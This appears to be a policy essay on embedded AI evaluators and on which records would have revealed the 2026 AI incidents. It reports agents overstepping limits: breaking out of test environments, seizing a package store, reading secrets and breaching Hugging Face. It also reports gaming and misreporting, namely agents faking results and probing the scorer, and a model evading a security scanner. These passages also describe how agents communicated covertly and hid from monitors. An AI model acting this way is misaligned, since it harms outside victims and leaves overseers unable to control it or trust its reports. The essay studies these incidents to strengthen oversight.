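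Thomas's best argument is about staff. He estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress is very unlikely to let an ordinary agency pay. At that rate, twelve teams of eleven would cost $132 million a year. He would fund this by charging companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten the body's budget. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined. That seems right for faults that only some companies have, but if all rely on the same weak safeguard, none gains from drawing attention to it.

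The danger is that the industry would control its own inspectors. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the body's board, as FINRA does, and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that the make-up of a board is enough to prevent this. They compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. They would not let industry fund whoever defines "safe", and would have public-interest organisations carry out the evaluations.

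FINRA's record gives some support to the doubters. In 2009 a committee of its board found that FINRA had missed chances to uncover a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, despite warnings. Government regulators missed chances too, so the case is weak evidence that officials would have done better.

Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit both money and access for several years, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Without such a commitment, an industry body would have less access than a bank examiner, however independent its board. Thomas would also let the supervising agency enforce the rules against developers directly. To do this well, the agency would need its own right to see developers' records. Otherwise, it would know only what the industry's examiners had chosen to look at.

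## What the first embedded evaluators were given

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted private evaluators under agreements made in autumn 2026, although no agency or industry body required them to. These placements are the closest thing so far to a trial of embedded inspection, and their terms are good evidence of how much a developer will show when no law compels it.

### Access like an employee's

In September Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Apollo Research calls this employee-equivalent access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo wants it to include all useful data, logs and documentation, including anything unfavourable the developer would rather hide. An evaluator with this access can open, run and ask about whatever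 an employee doing the same work could, without seeking permission for each item.

What employee-equivalent access covers depends on which employee the company has in mind. Somebody who sells subscriptions can't open the training data, and many researchers can't see other teams' work. The sensible comparison is with the staff who assess risk. But even they don't normally see board papers or confidential legal advice, and the company can fire them. Employee-equivalent access is therefore much less than a bank examiner's right to look into "all the affairs of the bank". An evaluator also needs the right to publish without the company's permission, which employees don't have.

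TecnoAndroid gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider needs this kind of access to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

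METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, it will learn little about how the public misuses the models. It also can't read a lawyer's investigation of an incident if that investigation is privileged.

Evaluators can usually do without knowing a model's architecture, or internal design, but it matters for at least one safety question, which is whether the model still reasons in text that people can read. A developer could build a model that carries its intermediate reasoning steps forward as numbers instead of text. METR would probably notice that the transcripts contained less reasoning, but the exclusion of architecture details might prevent it from learning why.

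Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing what the company removed. METR apparently had to bargain for these terms. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

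METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Trying out an evaluator on a small job first is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason not to displease the company.

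### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. It calls the organisations' staff "embedded assessors".

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after redaction |
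| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring system | Not stated | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Not stated | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to help find and fix faults | Not stated | What it learns as the work proceeds |

These are four quite different jobs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. METR's assignment is closer to an inspection. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. Picking the largest run is also a good rule, because a company can't easily use it to steer METR towards a harmless one. METR could still miss a problem that occurred only in a smaller run.

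Apollo will test the four claims about subversion that it had already proposed. Its access covers those claims, specific models and agreed periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. While reading transcripts for signs of subversion, Apollo might notice that a test environment has an open route to the internet. That is a serious hazard, but it doesn't clearly bear on any of the four claims, so Apollo might need OpenAI's agreement to investigate it.

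### How close each comes to the standard

The table compares a bank examiner's position with two evaluator placements: the deepest one at Anthropic and the one at OpenAI with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine? | Mostly METR, outside the excluded categories | Apollo, within agreed claims, models and periods | The examiner |
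| May staff speak freely? | Anthropic encourages them to | Only approved staff, unless Apollo first involves OpenAI | Yes, under oath if necessary |
| Can the findings come out? | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Yes, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence | Normally no, because examination reports are confidential |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment from developers for risk assessments | OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for testing | Banks, through compulsory fees |
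| Who can end it? | Anthropic, since no law requires it to continue | OpenAI, and the pilot lasts only four months | Congress |

On these terms, METR's access at Anthropic is close to employee-equivalent, and Apollo's at OpenAI isn't. The two arrangements differ most importantly in who chooses the subject and who may talk. Neither gives the evaluator a right to stay.

OpenAI's critics focus on the gap between Altman's pledge and the result. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, replied that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. A spokesperson added that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI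 expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Ahmad has a point about depth, since a team that can query checkpoints and read training transcripts gets far more than testers usually did a year earlier. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and a pilot limited to agreed questions doesn't provide that. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says it doesn't meet the pledge.

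### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator which records are worth opening and, as Von Arx puts it, "help you find your blind spots". An engineer who has worked on a training run for three months knows which week went badly. A good opening question is "Which part would you check first if you were me?"

Whom evaluators interview matters as much as what they ask. Bank examiners ask several people the same question, but this works less well if the company picks all of them, because the company can leave out the person who disagrees. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews, among other conditions. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter an employee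 with a complaint about her manager.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for nine days:

1. Apollo looks for the gap in the monitor's logs. If it finds the gap, it can report it, subject to redaction.
2. If the logs are outside its agreed access, it asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement.
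3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because one engineer can easily be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. But readers who learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something won't know whether it was important. The request could also expose the engineer. If only five approved employees work on that monitor, OpenAI can probably guess which of them spoke.

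### The three dismissals

This risk is credible because OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, stating that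 Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They insisted the company doesn't fire anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. They also said many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

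Neither side has published the evidence needed to settle this: the policy as it stood at the time, the messages that OpenAI thinks broke it, and a record of how the company treated other employees who sent similar messages. OpenAI may have a good case, because it has real secrets and METR also works inside a direct competitor.

A developer can reduce the chance of such a dispute with a clear rule about what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues works fairly well, because employees don't have to judge each sentence before saying it. A list of people approved to talk to evaluators also gives staff some certainty, but it silences everyone else. Wang warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If her former colleagues believe her, they will tell OpenAI's assessors less, whether or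 not she is right about the dismissals.

### Can six people do the job?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the placement to resident bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

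A simple calculation supports him. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. If each of the six spent 40 hours a week reading them, at ten minutes a transcript, together they would read 1,440, or about 1.4 percent.

But 1,440 transcripts is nearly 30 times as many as the 50 or so that people at Anthropic review, and a random sample of that size would very probably reveal any fault that occurs in more than about one in 480 of the flagged transcripts. Six people is also not a tiny team by the standards of bank supervision. The New York Fed assigned an average of 12 people directly to each of its largest firms, which are far bigger than Anthropic. However, METR has to invent much of its method as it goes, without the kind of manuals that bank examiners follow.

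A better measure is how many questions the team can answer. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At about 27 person-weeks per question, six people working 46 weeks a year could answer about ten such questions. Ten well-chosen investigations a year would be very valuable, but they wouldn't amount to an audit of the company.

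### Who else the evaluators work for

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a doubtful fit because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services to businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. A harsh report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's own sales.

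In Anthropic's defence, Accenture is a large company that doesn't depend on any one partner, and Faculty, its AI business, is responsible for the evaluation work. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, which a commercial firm can do competently. Anthropic also says its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That limits the harm from a conflict of interest, but it also means readers should give Accenture's findings less weight than METR's.

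Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is mildly reassuring about its motives, but Goodfire might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, so it isn't an ideal evaluator of the company.

METR avoids charging developers fees, but it isn't fully independent of them. For the acceleration study, Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. More importantly, METR needs the companies' consent to come back, and a nonprofit whose influence depends on access has some reason to keep them happy.

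### What the evaluators have published

As of early December, neither METR's team at Anthropic nor the four organisations at OpenAI seem to have published findings from these placements. The closest thing is METR's work on acceleration, published on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the embedded placement and is separate from it.

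The terms were weaker. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just narrow categories, which let it remove so much of the key evidence. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and how far its conclusions depended on it.

Readers can therefore check only part of the argument, although METR's judgement may well be right. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

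The study is still a good argument for long visits. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but that it has little confidence in this conclusion and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. A team that left after two weeks might have reported its first impression with more confidence.

Publication terms have improved quickly. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot that summer, OpenAI escorted both evaluators on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring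 system in pilot review*. By November, Apollo had obtained the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The first report from METR's embedded team will test whether Anthropic's narrower rules work. If the company now classifies as architecture the kind of detail it removed in November, the new rules will have made little difference.

### What an official would have, and what she would lack

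A government inspector could stay when the company wanted her to leave. This would have been useful after the summer pilot. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes. An inspector with standing access could go back and test them.

A government inspector could also insist on seeing records that the contracts exclude and choose whom to interview. Staff who spoke to her could have legal protection. Federal law forbids banks from punishing employees who report possible violations to bank regulators, and obstructing a bank examination is a crime. An employee who confides in a private evaluator relies mainly on company policy for protection. The inspector could also require the developer to respond to her findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that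 embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

METR's team has two advantages over a bank examiner. It already has people who know how to run these investigations, and it can publish its findings. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold for faster research, anyone could read that judgement alongside the company's own. A bank examiner who reached a similar view would have put it in a confidential letter. The bank would have had to answer, but depositors might never have heard about it.

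Evaluators and officials could therefore help each other without sharing secrets. METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An inspector with a legal right of access could use that table as a list of records to request when she starts.

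## Which records held the signs of the 2026 incidents

Before an incident, an inspector has to guess which records will matter. The incidents of 2026 can inform that guess because developers have described some of them in enough detail to show where the first sign appeared and whether anyone saw it. The break-in at Hugging Face is by far the best documented.

### Two months of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the incident back to the spring. OpenAI's agents trained and took tests in environments meant to isolate them. They got their software from a package store called Artifactory, which many of them shared.

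On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

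A month later, OpenAI's security staff found the same kind of activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' heavy use brought the store down on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again and had a new message board. On 11 July they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

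Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents' activity on its own network. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach, and that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package store. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

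The events before the break-in fall into roughly five signs.

| Date | Sign | Where it was recorded | Who at OpenAI noticed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent asks other agents for a file | Training transcripts and the package store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| About 26 May | Agents exchange notes and reach the internet | Whatever the internal team wrote down | One internal team |
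| 27 June | Scanning inside the network, linked to the message board | Security alert and responders' notes | On-call responders, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents control the package store | Security incident file | Responders, who rebuilt the store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new board | Test transcripts and the package store | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |

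OpenAI staff noticed three of the five signs. The earliest sign was in the training transcripts, but an inspector could have used the later ones much more easily because staff had already identified them.

OpenAI's staff had the information, so their failure was mostly one of not understanding it or not acting on it. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the board or its significance when staff repaired the store on 5 and 6 July. An inspector who traced the June finding upwards would have noticed that it hadn't reached those leaders.

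### Which access would have been early enough

A pre-release test would never have happened, because OpenAI didn't intend to release the model that did most of the hacking. A quarterly report covering April to June, due 30 days after the quarter ended, would have arrived on 30 July.

An incident report might have arrived before the break-in at Hugging Face, depending on the deadline. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. But the company would first have had to decide that the alert qualified, and its on-call staff didn't think it was a reason to stop the test.

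An inspector with standing access to the incident log could have read about the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, without searching millions of transcripts or knowing about the store in advance. She could have asked what else the agents could reach and who had decided to let them continue, and, after the repairs, asked to see the decision to restart the tests. OpenAI gives the date of the restart, but not the reasons for it or who approved it.

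She might have agreed with the on-call staff, though, and she would also have needed the power or influence to get the test stopped.

Transcripts would have warned the inspector earlier, but reading them would have taken much more work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board by 13 July. If there were 30,000 agents, 4 percent of them used the board, and by the sampling calculation for training runs, 75 random transcripts would very probably have included one of theirs. But only about 50 agents had found the board in its first few hours, so she would have needed about 1,800 transcripts at that stage for the same chance.

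These transcripts were also often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so software would have had to do nearly all of the reading.

OpenAI says its current software for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a best case, since OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened. Before July, such monitoring focused on staff's use of coding agents rather than on training and testing. An inspector could have found this gap without reading any transcripts by asking what share of all agent activity the monitors covered.

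Ordinary test results contained another clue. No model had ever solved 198 of OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). The first note, in May, also came from an agent whose task depended on something it couldn't get. A list of tasks with no successes takes almost no work to produce and would have been a good guide to which transcripts to read first.

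An overall rate of misbehaviour would have been less useful to an inspector, because it would have hidden an increase in serious cases. When OpenAI later searched the transcripts of a training run that had helped produce the main model, it found that total unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

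### What METR and Redwood could establish afterwards

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn when a developer lets them in after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three investigators originally planned to spend two days on site at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days.

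OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. The 27 June decision to let the test continue fell within those dates, but it was also excluded because none of the seven agreed questions covered OpenAI's response.

Most of the data arrived late. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. They also received the full contents of the main message board, but only late on the last day of their first visit. During the second visit, they checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 15 messages about the attack and looking for the agents that had written them, but found only three of those agents. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity.

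For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated the check with 100 randomly chosen messages and found the likely author of 99. The check uses one record to measure what is missing from another, as capture-recapture does.

The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the others. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. A developer therefore can't count on its agents to report each other.

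METR and OpenAI also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they already had a way to produce answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. The difference affects the remedy, since better protection for the answers wouldn't remove a motive to attack the scorer. METR can't be certain of the motive, but nobody outside OpenAI could have raised the question without reading the transcripts.

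On the third visit the investigators learned that some agents had faked results in their own transcripts. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log after the event.

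An inspector should compare an agent's transcript with network logs and other records that the agent can't reach, because the transcript alone doesn't prove what the agent did. Even those records may not be safe. The agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

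The most important thing missing was the ability to use the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible first response to a dangerous model, but it ruled out trying to reproduce the behaviour, which METR's proposal for investigations calls for. OpenAI could have kept one copy on an isolated system for those tests.

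The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of it, worth about $400,000. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

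OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. But METR admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, and there is no good reason to doubt them.

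### Other incidents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes problems that OpenAI found while its staff were using an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed how far the model would go to get round restrictions. In one case, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to avoid a security scanner.

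OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, since each action can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access. It did not give dates for the incidents or the pause.

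Outsiders had already seen one trace of the problem. During an internal test, OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model also submitted them to a public programming contest on GitHub. Several contestants used its idea before OpenAI withdrew the submission. Anyone who found the submission there would probably have seen only a useful contribution. An inspector would also have needed the model's instructions to recognise it as a sign of trouble.

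This case is fairly good evidence for monitored internal use, because OpenAI found the problem itself and stopped. It is also evidence against relying on a fixed set of tests.

The break-ins caused by Anthropic's misconfigured tests began in April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. The fault in a misconfigured test environment is in its settings before any model starts work, so an inspector with a list of planned tests and their network connections could have staff check that each environment is closed. This would probably have been the easiest way to prevent any of the incidents here.

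In three more cases, the dates show when the event happened or how long outsiders took to learn of it, but not where the first sign appeared. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was active on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model was involved in an incident during a test in May. OpenAI had another incident in a training run on 20 September.

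| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Record with the first sign | Access most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | First note on 12 May, break-in on 11–13 July | Some signs in late May, its role on 20 July | The breach on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Training transcripts | Searches of transcripts during the run, or the incident log from 27 June |
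| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before 20 July | During internal use | 20 July | Transcripts of internal tests and use | Inventory of internal models, with transcripts |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Probably the settings of the test environments | Test plans and a check of network connections |
| Google's Gemini test | May | By September | September | Unclear | Probably test plans and transcripts |
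| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | Unclear | Probably the agent's transcript and the portal's logs |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably training transcripts |

At least five of the six cases arose in training, testing or internal use. The first sign was in transcripts in two cases, and probably in the settings of test environments in a third. An official would not have found the first sign of any of these three in a test of a finished product or in a quarterly report with fixed contents. It is unclear where the first sign was in the other three cases.

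Six cases are too few to show which record is generally best for spotting incidents, and they aren't a random selection. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim that noticed and went public, which helped OpenAI recognise its own involvement. A model that quietly sabotaged its developer's research would have no outside victim, so such cases could easily be missing from the table. The access that works best for detecting break-ins might do little to reveal that kind of sabotage.

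Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were, because OpenAI's later reviewers knew what they were looking for. On 27 June the responders had an alert that agents were behaving like hackers in a hacking test, and they may have correctly dismissed many similar alerts. A fair trial would be to give experienced inspectors all of that month's alerts, without telling them about Hugging Face, and ask which ones they would pursue. If they picked 50, including this one, the log would be useful, but they would still have 50 alerts to investigate.

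An inspector can also have access to a record and miss the part that matters. The section of the package store that contained the main message board held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it. Only about 1.2 million of them belonged to the agents' messages and shared files, and most of those were fragments of files. An inspector with full access could have opened the store on the morning of the attack without noticing the messages.
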